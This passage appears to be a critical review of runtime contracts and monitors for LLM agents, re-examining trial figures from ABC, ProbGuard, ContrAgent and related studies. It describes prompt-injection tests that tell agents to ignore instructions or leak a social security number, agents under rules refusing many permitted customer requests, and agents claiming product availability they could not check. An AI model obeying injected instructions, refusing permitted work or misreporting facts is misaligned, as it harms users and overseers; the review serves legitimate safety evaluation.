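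These conversations were short, and the model that drifted played the customer, not the agent. The estimate of the level is also shaky. Dongre and colleagues infer a restoring force because high values tend to be followed by decreases, but in a short series this often happens by chance, even without such a force. Still, if drift can level off without a contract, levelling off under a contract doesn't show that the contract caused it. Testing that would require comparing the levels with and without enforcement.

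### Predicting a particular violation

A drift score shows that an agent's behaviour is unusual, but not which rule it is about to break. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the probability of a specific violation. Bhardwaj discusses an earlier version, Pro2Guard, as the competitor with the most similar method.

The developer picks a few true-or-false conditions, and each possible combination of them is a state. The software counts how often each state follows another in recorded sessions. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. For each state, a model checker calculates the probability that an agent starting there never reaches an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or re-prompts it with a warning.

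For the shop, the recorded sessions might give these chances for the next step:

| Current state | Calm customer | Angry customer | Session closed | Unapproved refund attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm customer | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Angry customer | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Let x be the probability of staying safe when starting in the calm state, and y the probability when starting in the angry state. Then x = 0.8x + 0.1y + 0.1 and y = 0.2x + 0.5y + 0.2, which gives x = 0.875 and y = 0.75. With θ = 0.8, the monitor steps in as soon as the customer gets angry, before the agent has tried anything forbidden. With θ = 0.9, it steps in at the start of every session.

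Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, with an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response to a predicted violation | θ | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | n/a | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent makes it safe mainly by preventing it from doing much. Re-prompting looks better because it let the agent finish almost as many tasks as the most lenient stopping rule, with half the unsafe behaviour.

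The other test used a simulated self-driving car, controlled by neural networks and hand-written rules, with no language model. At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios and raised no false alarms on safe drives. The warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, three of them less than a second ahead. The longest warning in the paper, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also flagged every safe scenario, so its alarms did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

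Wang and Wei learned each chain from only 30 recorded runs. They calculated that they would need 185 to 1,016 runs for driving to guarantee, with 95% confidence, estimates within 0.1 of the true probability. For the household tasks, they calculated a stronger guarantee, which would need 530 to about 100,000 runs. They say the experiments test whether the warnings are useful and don't certify the models.

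More recordings don't help if the states leave out something important. The shop's chain doesn't record whether a supervisor has approved the refund, so it gives the same risk for an angry customer either way. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantees don't cover this kind of error. The shop would also have to record new sessions after every change of model.

I still expect the shop to learn more from such a chain than from ABC's drift equation, because the shop can check the chain's predictions by counting. If the monitor gives each of 100 sessions a 25% chance of an unapproved refund, about 25 should attempt one. ProbGuard can also handle deadlines by adding a countdown to the state and treating the state as unsafe when the countdown expires. With the soft score as the condition, it could estimate the chance that the agent will miss its recovery window and hand the conversation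 to staff early.

### Combining the contracts of two agents

Companies often split work between several agents. Suppose the shop uses a complaints agent, which talks to the customer, looks up the order and obtains the approval, and a payment agent, which pays the refund. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which two such contracts combine into one for the whole chain:

| Condition | What it requires | Example in the shop |
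|---|---|---|
| C1, interface | The first agent's output has the form that the second expects | The case file contains an order number and an amount |
| C2, assumptions | The first agent's final state, together with a handoff condition, guarantees the second agent's preconditions | An approval is on record when the payment agent starts |
| C3, governance | The second agent's rules forbid nothing that the first agent's rules allow | The payment agent may do everything the complaints agent may do |
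| C4, recovery | The second agent's preconditions hold after any corrective action by the first | A rewritten case file still contains the order number |

C1 and C2 come from earlier work on contracts, and Bhardwaj presents C3 and C4 as new. The theorem then states that if each agent satisfies its own contract, the chain satisfies the combined one. It covers only agents that never break a soft constraint.

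The contracts have no postconditions, so for C2 Bhardwaj assumes only that the first agent's invariants hold in its final state. Invariants must hold from the first step, when the complaints agent has no approval yet, so "an approval is on record" can't be one of them and the handoff condition has to include it. In practice, the shop needs a program between the two agents that checks the approval before the payment agent starts.

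C4 is too strict as written, because it applies to every state in which the first agent might take corrective action. If the complaints agent rewrites a rude greeting in its first turn, the payment agent's preconditions can't hold afterwards, because nobody has looked up the order yet. They only need to hold at the handoff, where the same program can check them.

### Agents with different permissions

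The complaints agent may write to customers but not pay refunds, and the payment agent may pay refunds but not write to customers. This is an ordinary division of labour, and it limits the damage that either agent can do. C3 forbids it:

Allowed(G_A) ∩ Prohibited(G_B) = ∅

The first agent (A) may write to customers and the second (B) may not, so the intersection of A's permissions and B's prohibitions isn't empty. The condition applies in only one direction, so the complaints agent's ban on refunds causes no problem. Each agent in a chain therefore needs every permission that any earlier agent had, though it can have more.

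C3 doesn't achieve its purpose either. The combined contract contains both agents' governance constraints. If each constraint applies to every action in the chain, the payment agent's first refund breaks the complaints agent's ban on refunds, and C3 doesn't prevent this. If each constraint applies only to its own agent's actions, the two sets can't conflict and the chain doesn't need C3.

The appendix gives a different version of C3, which requires only that the two sets of rules don't conflict. The shop's agents would probably pass, since a ban on refunds and a ban on messages don't contradict each other. Bhardwaj's test scenarios, which involve a chain of three loan-processing agents, use a more sensible version. In these scenarios, a breach occurs when an agent's own rules permit something that the chain's rules forbid, such as looking at demographic data. The shop could adopt that version,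 with one set of rules for the chain and a narrower set for each agent.

### Five agents in a row

For agents that satisfy their contracts only with some probability, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities. If five agents each succeed with probability 0.95, and each of the four handoffs with probability 0.98, the chain succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.714

To reach 0.95 for the whole chain, each of the nine parts would need about 0.994.

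The multiplication assumes that once the handoff has worked, the second agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the first. But agents that run on the same model may well fail on the same cases. Bhardwaj draws opposite conclusions from this, writing in the main text that the product is then too optimistic and in the appendix that it is too cautious when successes are positively correlated.

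The appendix is correct if the individual probabilities are. Suppose two agents each fail in 5% of sessions. If they fail in the same sessions, perhaps because they share a model that is weak in Portuguese, the chain succeeds in 95% of sessions. If the failures are independent, it succeeds in 90.25%, and if they never coincide, in 90%. For the five-agent chain, the worst case is 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67, which is not far below the 0.714 for independent failures.

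A shared model does more harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the complaints agent gets 5% of cases wrong and a reviewing agent catches 90% of ordinary mistakes. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the complaints agent and so catches only half of them, 2.5% of cases go out wrong instead of 0.5%. The success rates estimated for individual agents may also be wrong. A payment agent that succeeded in 95% of tests with tidy case files may do worse with the files the complaints agent writes, so the shop should test the whole chain.

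Bhardwaj adds up the deviations of the agents and handoffs. With 0.02 per agent and 0.01 per handoff, the total for the five-agent chain is 0.14. If these numbers are shares of failed soft constraints, the sum is needlessly high. For example, if two agents each break one of their five soft constraints, the chain has broken two of ten, which is still 20%.

The chain's recovery window is the larger of the two agents' windows, not their sum. If the complaints agent has k = 2 and the payment agent has k = 3, the chain has k = 3, because each agent has to recover within its own part of the work. This is correct as long as ABC ends the window when an agent finishes, so that no lapse can cross the handoff. Without that cut-off, two agents with those windows that both write to the customer could send five bad replies in a row, two at the end of the first agent's work and three at the start of the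 second's, without either missing its deadline. A shop that drops the cut-off should pass the count of bad replies on with the case.

All of this applies to agents that work one after another. Bhardwaj leaves parallel agents and agents that supervise others to future work.

### Budgets for several agents

Limits on resource use are easier to combine, because a program can add up what each agent has used. Ye and Tan's contracts cover agents that delegate work. Their main rule, called conservation, is that the agents together may not use more than the total budget for each resource. An agent that delegates can only divide the budget it has received, however many levels of delegation there are.

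Suppose the shop allows 100,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, for a complicated complaint. The coordinating agent keeps 10% in reserve (Ye and Tan suggest 10–15%) and gives three agents 30,000 each. If the first finishes after using 20,000, its unused 10,000 joins the reserve, and an agent with a harder subtask can draw up to 20,000 extra tokens from it.

In a test with three agents that researched 50 topics, Ye and Tan found no violations of the conservation rule. The rule covers the budgets handed out, which a program controls, so this result was almost guaranteed. Actual use is harder to limit because the monitor can count a model call's tokens only after the call ends. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it. The excess of 16,000 is more than a 15% reserve on the 100,000 tokens available, so the total would have gone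 over if the other agents had used their full shares. The shop could prevent this by capping the length of each answer and refusing any call that could use more tokens than are left.

Ye and Tan also report that contracts cut token use by 90% on 70 programming problems, from an average of 34,606 to 3,461. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The 50,000-token limit can't explain much of the saving, because average use was well below it even without contracts. The agents under contract were also allowed three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts included the remaining budget.

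*MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) puts similar limits in a file separate from the agents' own instructions. A developer declares which tools each agent may call, how often, and to whom it may delegate, and the software blocks anything else at runtime. A limit on the number of calls would have stopped the two agents that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, but a ban on undeclared delegation wouldn't have if they were allowed to talk to each other.

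The conservation rule would also fix the flaw in the refund contract that let one small approval cover several large refunds. If the shop treats a $60 approval as a budget for one order, each payment reduces the balance, and several agents can't pay out more than $60 between them. As with the customer who opened two chats, the payment system has to check the balance and pay in a single operation.

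## What the trial of Agent Behavioral Contracts on live models found

The formulas for long sessions use rates of compliance and recovery that only tests on real models can supply. Bhardwaj ran four experiments for the ABC paper, totalling 1,980 sessions. The agent was always a financial adviser, and its ten tasks included retirement planning, debt consolidation and a risk assessment for a new investor.

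### How the trial worked

| Experiment | Models | Turns per session | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without a contract | 7 | 6 | 420 |
| Longer sessions | 4 | 12 | 240 |
| Adversarial prompts at turn 3 | 4 | 6 | 720 |
| Ablation (parts of the contract removed) | 4 | 6 | 600 |

The contract had 12 constraints to check at every turn. The published averages are consistent with six being hard and six soft. The hard constraints included bans on leaking personal data and making unauthorised trades, and a mandatory risk disclaimer. The soft ones covered tone, confidence and cost. GPT-4o-mini received each reply together with all 12 constraints and judged which ones held.

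Contracted agents differed from uncontracted ones in three ways. Their prompts included the rules, a monitor checked their behaviour during the session, and they got one retry whenever a reply broke a soft constraint. Uncontracted agents' prompts only described the setting and the task, and Bhardwaj replayed their sessions through the same evaluator afterwards. The software logged hard violations but didn't block them or trigger a retry.

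In the first experiment, each model ran the same ten tasks three times per condition, for a total of 30 sessions per condition. The agents seem only to have written replies, since Bhardwaj lists tool-calling agents among the cases still to be tested. An agent with no way to trade will easily obey a ban on unauthorised trades.

### Results with and without a contract

| Model | Hard compliance, with / without | Soft score, with / without | Soft violations per session, with / without |
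|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.831 / 1.000 | 6.07 / 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.946 / 0.914 | 0.819 / 0.970 | 6.50 / 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.831 / 0.998 | 6.10 / 0.03 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.989 / 0.986 | 0.812 / 0.939 | 6.77 / 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 / 0.997 | 0.855 / 0.987 | 5.23 / 0.00 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.882 / 0.838 | 0.810 / 0.987 | 6.83 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.845 / 0.993 | 5.57 / 0.00 |
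| Mean | 0.973 / 0.961 | 0.829 / 0.982 | 6.15 / 0.10 |

Hard compliance was slightly higher with a contract. Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 account for about 90% of the difference, and Bhardwaj found no significant change in the other five models. The software did nothing about hard violations, so the gain probably came from telling the agents the rules, although Bhardwaj credits runtime enforcement. A company could have gotten most of the gain by adding the rules to its prompt.

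Even the size of Opus's gain is uncertain. Bhardwaj reports a gain of 3.2 percentage points, but also a fall in hard violations from 2.07 to 1.93 per session. With 36 hard checks in a session, 2.07 violations would give a score of about 0.94 without the contract, so the contract would have added less than half a percentage point.

However, agents with a contract broke about one soft constraint per turn, while agents without one broke almost none.

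### Hidden violations or new ones

Bhardwaj calls this the transparency effect and considers it the central finding. On this reading, the violations were already occurring and the contract made them visible, just as a new test suite reveals bugs a program already had.

The trial's control group contradicts this. The replay applied the full contract to the uncontracted agents' sessions, so it should have detected any soft violations that had gone unnoticed. It detected 0.10 per session. Bhardwaj replies that an agent without a contract has no soft constraints to violate. That explains why a company without a contract wouldn't notice violations, but not why the replay detected so few.

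The figures for uncontracted agents are also inconsistent. A model with no soft violations must have a soft score of 1, but Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini have 0.00 violations and scores of 0.987 and 0.993. Grok-4 Fast's score of 0.939 implies about 2.2 violations per session, but its reported count is 0.17. If the scores are right and the counts are wrong, uncontracted agents averaged about 0.65 violations, which is still far below 6.15.

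The soft-violation counts in the contracted sessions are suspiciously regular. For GPT-5.2, the gap between the two conditions is 33.8 standard deviations, which is possible only if nearly all sessions had the same count. The published numbers fit 28 sessions with six soft violations and two with seven. For DeepSeek-R1, they fit 27 sessions with six and three with seven. Lapses in tone would vary more between a question about debt and one about estate planning, so it is more likely that one particular constraint failed at every turn.

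### Other explanations for the gap

The rules in the prompt may have made the replies worse. An agent given a list of regulatory duties might write stiffly or hedge every statement, and so score lower for tone or confidence.

The evaluator may also have treated the two groups differently, although it was meant to be the same for both. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the August sequel to the ABC paper, describes a bug of this kind in an earlier version of AgentAssert. One part of the software stored values in a nested structure and another in a flat list. A constraint could therefore pass during enforcement and fail during measurement, which gave one contract two different compliance rates. The description of the bug doesn't specify which experiments it affected.

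The evaluator could have erred in either direction. If it missed real violations in the uncontracted sessions, Bhardwaj's conclusion would be right, but the comparison meant to support it would be invalid.

A new judge could separate these explanations by scoring all the replies in random order, without knowing which agents had a contract:

| Explanation | Soft violations the new judge would find |
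|---|---|
| The rules in the prompt made the replies worse | About six per session with a contract, almost none without |
| The evaluator raised false alarms in contracted sessions | Almost none in either group |
| The evaluator missed violations in uncontracted sessions | About six per session in both groups |

This wouldn't require new sessions, because Bhardwaj recorded every reply. A breakdown by constraint would also help. If the constraint that kept failing was the cost limit, for example, the reason might simply be that a prompt with rules is longer.

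Finding out which part of the contract changed the agents' behaviour would require new sessions. No condition had the rules in the prompt without the monitor, which would show what a company gets from a better prompt alone. There was also no condition with the monitor and retries but without the rules, which would show what enforcement adds when the agent hasn't read them. One condition in the ablation comes close to a prompt-only test, because its monitor only logged violations and couldn't change the replies. It had as many soft violations as the full contract, but there are reasons to doubt that result.

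### Twelve-turn sessions

The second experiment doubled the length of the sessions to test ABC's drift model, in which drift settles at a stable level under a contract:

| Model | Soft violations in 6 turns | Soft violations in 12 turns | Recovery rate | Mean drift | Highest drift | Fitted long-run drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6.07 | 15.70 | 100% | 0.109 | 0.169 | 0.500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.50 | 18.63 | 100% | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.349 |
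| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.23 | 9.80 | 50% | 0.069 | 0.144 | 0.500 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.83 | 19.27 | 17% | 0.198 | 0.264 | 0.259 |

In sessions with twice as many turns, Llama had roughly twice as many violations, while the other three models had more than two and a half times as many. Bhardwaj describes the violations as roughly proportional to session length, but that is true only of Llama. GPT-5.2's drift stayed at about 0.083 until turn 8 and then rose to 0.169 by turn 12.

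In this trial, drift equals the share of checks that failed. GPT-5.2 failed an average of 6.07 of the 72 checks in a six-turn session, which is 0.084, exactly its reported drift. The same calculation reproduces the figures for the other six models. GPT-5.2 therefore went from one failed check per turn to about two. Bhardwaj says the experiments confirm that the other half of the drift score, which compares the agent's recent actions with its usual ones, gives early warning of violations, but that half has no visible effect on the published averages.

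If drift means the same thing in the longer sessions, it also implies hard violations that Bhardwaj doesn't list separately. Opus would have had about seven per 12-turn session, compared with 1.93 in six turns, which would be more worrying than anything in the soft scores.

According to the abstract, contracts kept long-run drift below 0.27. But 0.264 was the highest drift observed within 12 turns, while drift was still rising. When Bhardwaj fitted the drift model to the data, the long-run level was above 0.27 for three of the four live models. For two of those three, it was exactly 0.500, which suggests that the fitting program hit an upper limit.

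Bhardwaj also predicted that drift would grow without limit in uncontracted agents, but reports no drift for them on the grounds that they have no contract to drift from. However, the evaluator counted between 0.00 and 0.67 soft violations per 12-turn session in these agents. Their drift from soft violations would have been almost zero if measured in the same way as for the contracted agents.

The recovery rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 recovered from every violation but still committed more than one new violation per turn, so a correction apparently had no effect on the next reply. Bhardwaj says Llama and Mistral had low recovery rates because they respond less well to corrections. But both had a 100% recovery rate under the full contract in the ablation's six-turn sessions.

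The retries may not all have taken place. Bhardwaj reports 2,520 model calls for the first experiment, exactly six for each of the 420 sessions. Soft violations on nearly every contracted turn should have added around a thousand calls for retries, though the total may count turns rather than calls.

### Adversarial prompts

In the third experiment, the user turned hostile at turn 3. Some told the agent to ignore all previous instructions (injection), some gave it contradictory policies (conflicting advice), and some made requests at the edge of what the contract allowed (boundary push). These are the hard compliance scores of the contracted agents:

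| Model | Before the attack | After injection | After conflicting advice | After boundary push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.939 | 0.911 |

Six of the 12 combinations have a perfect score after the attack (Bhardwaj counts seven). The score fell in only two cases, and only slightly. However, Bhardwaj doesn't report hard compliance for the agents that faced the same attacks without a contract. Several of these models had near-perfect hard compliance without a contract in the first experiment, so they may have resisted the attacks equally well without one.

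Injection seemed to improve Mistral's behaviour, raising its hard compliance to 1.000 and reducing its soft violations. Bhardwaj suggests that models recognise the attack and become more careful. Short refusals would have the same effect on the scores, since they give the judge little to mark as a violation. So might empty replies, which the trial's software recorded whenever the cloud platform's content filter blocked a message. If the rules in the prompt were causing the soft violations, an agent that obeyed the injected instruction to ignore those rules would also have fewer violations. Reading a sample of the replies would quickly settle which explanation is right.

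GPT-5.2 had a recovery rate of 0% under all three attacks. Bhardwaj says this is because it had no hard violations to recover from. But recovery from hard violations was never attempted for any model in the trial, and in the ablation, agents with nothing to recover from had a recovery rate of 100%.

### The reliability index

ABC summarises an agent's behaviour in a single number between 0 and 1, the reliability index:

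Θ = α₁C + α₂(1 − D) + α₃ × 1/(1 + E) + α₄S

C is average compliance and D is average drift. E is the average number of steps an agent takes to recover, divided by the severity of the violation. S is compliance under stress divided by normal compliance. Bhardwaj left out the weights, but Bhardwaj and colleagues give them in the sequel as 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20.

With these weights, a much simpler formula reproduces all seven index values from the first experiment to within 0.001:

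Θ = 0.4 + 0.6 × (share of checks passed)

For GPT-5.2 this is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9157 ≈ 0.949. The 0.4 means every model got full marks for recovery and for behaviour under stress, although the first experiment didn't put any model under stress. The formula also fits the 12-turn sessions, where Mistral got full marks for recovery despite recovering from only 17% of its violations.

An agent can therefore fail one check in six and still reach 0.90, the threshold for being ready to deploy in AgentAssert's documentation. The index counts hard and soft violations equally. Mistral scored 0.908 despite averaging more than four hard violations per six-turn session.

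Bhardwaj also treats the index as a probability. One chart shows how many test sessions are needed to certify that each model satisfies its contract often enough, and it places each model at its index value as if that were its chance of a compliant session. That would mean about 91% of Mistral's sessions comply, which is very unlikely with so many hard violations.

In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe E as the number of violations, which makes the index even harder to compare across papers. By that definition, GPT-5.2 would have scored about 0.78 in the first experiment.

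### The ablation

An ablation removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Bhardwaj compared the full contract with four reduced versions. The results for GPT-5.2 show the pattern:

| Version | Soft score | Soft violations | Drift | Recovery rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full contract | 0.831 | 6.07 | 0.084 | 100% | 0.949 |
| Hard constraints only | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.084 | 100% | 0.975 |
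| Soft constraints only | 0.831 | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.741 |
| No constraints, drift tracking only | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.084 | 100% | 0.975 |
| All constraints, no recovery | 0.831 | 6.07 | 0.084 | 0% | 0.741 |

An agent with no constraints gets a better index than one with the full contract. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this doesn't reflect better behaviour, because the unconstrained agent has no checks to fail. The fall to 0.741 when recovery is removed also comes from the scoring. The soft score and the violations stay the same, and the index drops by about 0.2 only because its recovery term, which has a weight of 0.2, goes from full marks to zero. The version with only soft constraints also lacked recovery and dropped for the same reason, so its result can't be used to judge the value of hard constraints.

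Bhardwaj concludes that recovery contributes most to reliability and that no part of the contract is redundant. The table supports neither claim.

Bhardwaj describes the ablation as 600 independent sessions, each run under its own version of the contract. Several figures are difficult to reconcile with that:

- Drift is identical in all five versions for each of the four models. Separate runs normally differ. Llama, for instance, had 5.23 soft violations per session in the first experiment and 3.97 in the ablation, both under the full contract.
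- Drift in this trial is the share of failed checks, so it should be zero in the version with no constraints. Instead it equals the share that failed under the full contract.
- The ablation used 3.11 million tokens, or about 5,200 per session. The first experiment used about 24,500 per session of the same length.

All three would make sense if Bhardwaj had run 120 sessions under the full contract and scored each one five ways, because that would come to about 25,900 tokens per session. The paper explicitly rules this out, and there may be another explanation. Until someone checks the recordings, the ablation is better evidence about the index than about agents.

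### The missing check on the judge

Every result so far depends on GPT-4o-mini as the judge, even of its own replies. Bhardwaj planned to test the judge on 100 sessions, with 7,200 verdicts. A human expert in financial regulation, GPT-4o-mini and a Claude Haiku model would each assess every turn. The target was a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75 between the expert and each model. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

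The paper's discussion section doesn't contain the results Bhardwaj says are there. The promised comparison of how GPT-4o-mini judges itself with how it judges other models is missing too. This matters most for the soft constraints, where one systematic mistake per turn by the judge would be enough to produce the transparency effect.

Bhardwaj names several other limits. All the live sessions were about financial advice, with one wording per task and each model's default settings. Nobody has followed agents under contract over weeks of real use. The scores also depend on the contract, so an agent with a few easy rules will score higher than one with many strict rules.

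### A benchmark with the answers filled in

The monitor scored perfectly on ABC's benchmark of 200 written scenarios, but the scenarios come with the field values filled in, so the score is evidence about the engine, not about how agents behave. For example, in one type of scenario, a user tells the agent to ignore its instructions and reveal a customer's social security number, and the scenario already specifies whether the reply contained personal data.

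Bhardwaj rated 114 of the scenarios as difficult, mainly because the violation is subtle or takes several steps to recognise. But whoever filled in the fields has already recognised the violation, so the monitor receives the same value, "true", for a subtle leak as for an obvious one.

The benchmark is still useful for catching programming errors, for example after an update to AgentAssert. It is less suited to testing for false alarms, because only 23 of the 200 scenarios are free of violations. Bhardwaj goes too far in taking the high index for the 50 stress scenarios (0.974) as a sign that the system maintains its guarantees under attack. The agents' actions were fixed in advance, so the monitor couldn't have maintained or lost any guarantees. The index is also high for the whole benchmark (0.954), even though 117 of the 200 scenarios contain a hard violation.

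### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between contracted and uncontracted agents. The closest work is the test of Soteria by He and colleagues, where ABC helped in some cases and hurt in others.

AgentAssert's documentation describes a small live test with a contract for a shopping assistant, apparently with one session per model:

| Model | Turns | Hard violations | Soft violations | Index |
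|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 | 0 | 11 | 0.688 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.823 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.813 |

Two of the models had no soft violations in ten turns, whereas every contracted model in the paper had at least five in six turns, although the documentation calls these results consistent with the paper. The difference fits the suspicion that the paper's steady rate of one soft violation per turn came from something specific to the financial contract or its evaluator. The ranking is also odd, because Claude and Mistral both score higher than GPT-5.3, which had no hard violations. Both told customers that products were available without having access to the catalogue, which is a hard violation.

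The sequel is a much more careful study of a different question. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two agents fail on the same task. They registered their hypotheses in advance and scored the work with ordinary code instead of a model. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second, over 18,000 retail and financial tasks. The first agent always ran on the same Mistral model:

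| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% |
| Another model from Mistral | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% |
| A model from Google | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% |

When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 90% of the cases where at least one failed. Running the second agent on a different model weakened the association between their failures. Using a model from another company made no consistent further difference, contrary to one of the registered hypotheses.

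Part of the overlap may come from the handover, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's work harder. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found the overlap when the agents never saw each other's output.

These results agree with the first paper's appendix that multiplying the probabilities is too cautious for a chain in which both agents have to succeed. The same-model pair succeeded in 59.7% of cases, while multiplication predicts 38.1%. If the second agent is a backup, multiplication is far too optimistic, because both agents fail together about two and a half times as often as it predicts.

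## What enforcement costs in unfinished tasks, delay and upkeep

The ABC trial only logged hard violations, so it can't show how many tasks an agent leaves unfinished when a gate refuses its calls. Xiao and colleagues measured this for ContrAgent's gate using SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests under a standard operating procedure.

### Seven service desks

Every SOPBench task comes with a database, a set of rules with numeric limits, and a label showing whether the rules permit the customer's request. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of seven domains, three times each, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Success is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden requests that didn't go through.

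They compared four set-ups. In the first, nobody told the agent the rules. In the second, the rules were in its prompt. In the third, a second language model judged each call against the rules, and in the fourth, ContrAgent's gate did. All figures are in per cent:

| Domain | Success: no rules | Success: prompt | Success: guard | Success: ContrAgent | Safety: no rules | Safety: prompt | Safety: guard | Safety: ContrAgent |
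|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 70 | 58 | 42 | 70 | 65 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Driver licensing | 100 | 72 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Healthcare | 90 | 52 | 20 | 83 | 48 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Hotel | 100 | 30 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Library | 80 | 48 | 22 | 80 | 25 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| University | 100 | 92 | 33 | 100 | 8 | 82 | 88 | 83 |
| Online market | 100 | 92 | 15 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
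| Mean | 91 | 64 | 24 | 90 | 32 | 94 | 98 | 98 |

The set-up without rules is a weak baseline, because an agent that has never seen the rules will break them. A company would at least put its rules in the prompt. Compared with an agent prompted that way, the gate adds 4 points of safety and 26 points of success. The agent with the rules in its prompt was fairly safe, but it refused many customers whose requests were allowed.

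Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests, 50 of them forbidden, and the same percentages apply. With the rules in the prompt, the agent completes 608 of the 950 permitted requests and carries out three forbidden ones. With the gate, it completes 855 permitted requests and carries out one forbidden one. With the language-model guard, it completes 228 and also carries out one forbidden request.

Wrong verdicts had little to do with ContrAgent's remaining failures. In healthcare, the agent could have tried again after the refusal but didn't. In the university domain, it made a permitted change, but the benchmark checks only the outcome and couldn't distinguish this change from the forbidden one.

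Two things suggest that the contracts would perform less well elsewhere. First, SOPBench supplies its procedures as structured trees of conditions, and Xiao and colleagues compiled their contracts from those trees, so they had little prose to misread. Second, the same contracts did much worse on recorded SOPBench sessions. They detected only 54.7% of the unsafe sessions by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lowest share among 23 models. Xiao and colleagues attribute such misses to gaps in the rules, but those gaps had little visible effect in the live test. Perhaps the recorded agents had been told the rules, leaving only the less obvious violations to detect.

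Nobody tested the gate with the rules also in the prompt, although most companies would use both. In that setup, the agent might refuse many permitted requests itself, before the gate had anything to check.

### More rules and a weaker model

Xiao and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how many constraints applied to them:

| | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no rules | 93% | 82% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
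| Success, rules in prompt | 87% | 62% | 73% | 48% | 18% |
| Success, language-model guard | 68% | 26% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Success, ContrAgent | 78% | 77% | 86% | 83% | 100% |
| Safety, no rules | 79% | 44% | 29% | 10% | 0% |
| Safety, rules in prompt | 100% | 98% | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| Safety, language-model guard | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Safety, ContrAgent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |

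With one or two constraints, the prompt and the gate both reached 100% safety, but the agent with the prompt completed more permitted requests (87% against 78%). A company with two simple rules and little at stake may not need a gate. The gate did better with longer policies, because the prompted agent refused more requests as the policy grew.

Long policies hurt the language-model guard most. More constraints usually mean more calls, and each call is another chance for the guard to refuse wrongly. If a task takes five calls and one wrong refusal ends it, wrongly refusing 23% of calls is enough to cut success from 91% to 24%.

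On the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98% because its gate's decisions don't depend on how well the agent interprets the rules. ContrAgent's success still fell from 90% to 68%, because a gate can't make an agent more competent. A shop that uses ContrAgent and moves to a cheaper model should therefore expect about as many forbidden refunds as before but more unfinished cases.

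### The verifier tax

A widely quoted result seems to contradict this. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checker could intercept up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet the agent rarely completed more than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential empirical finding in their survey, but add that it rests on a single study and needs replication.

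Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 sessions of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, using two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the guarded set-up, the same model had three roles: a planner proposed the next step, an actor turned it into a tool call, and a verifier with the company's rules approved or rejected the call. The actor could try again after a rejection, but if the verifier rejected three attempts in a row, the software let the third one through.

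| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
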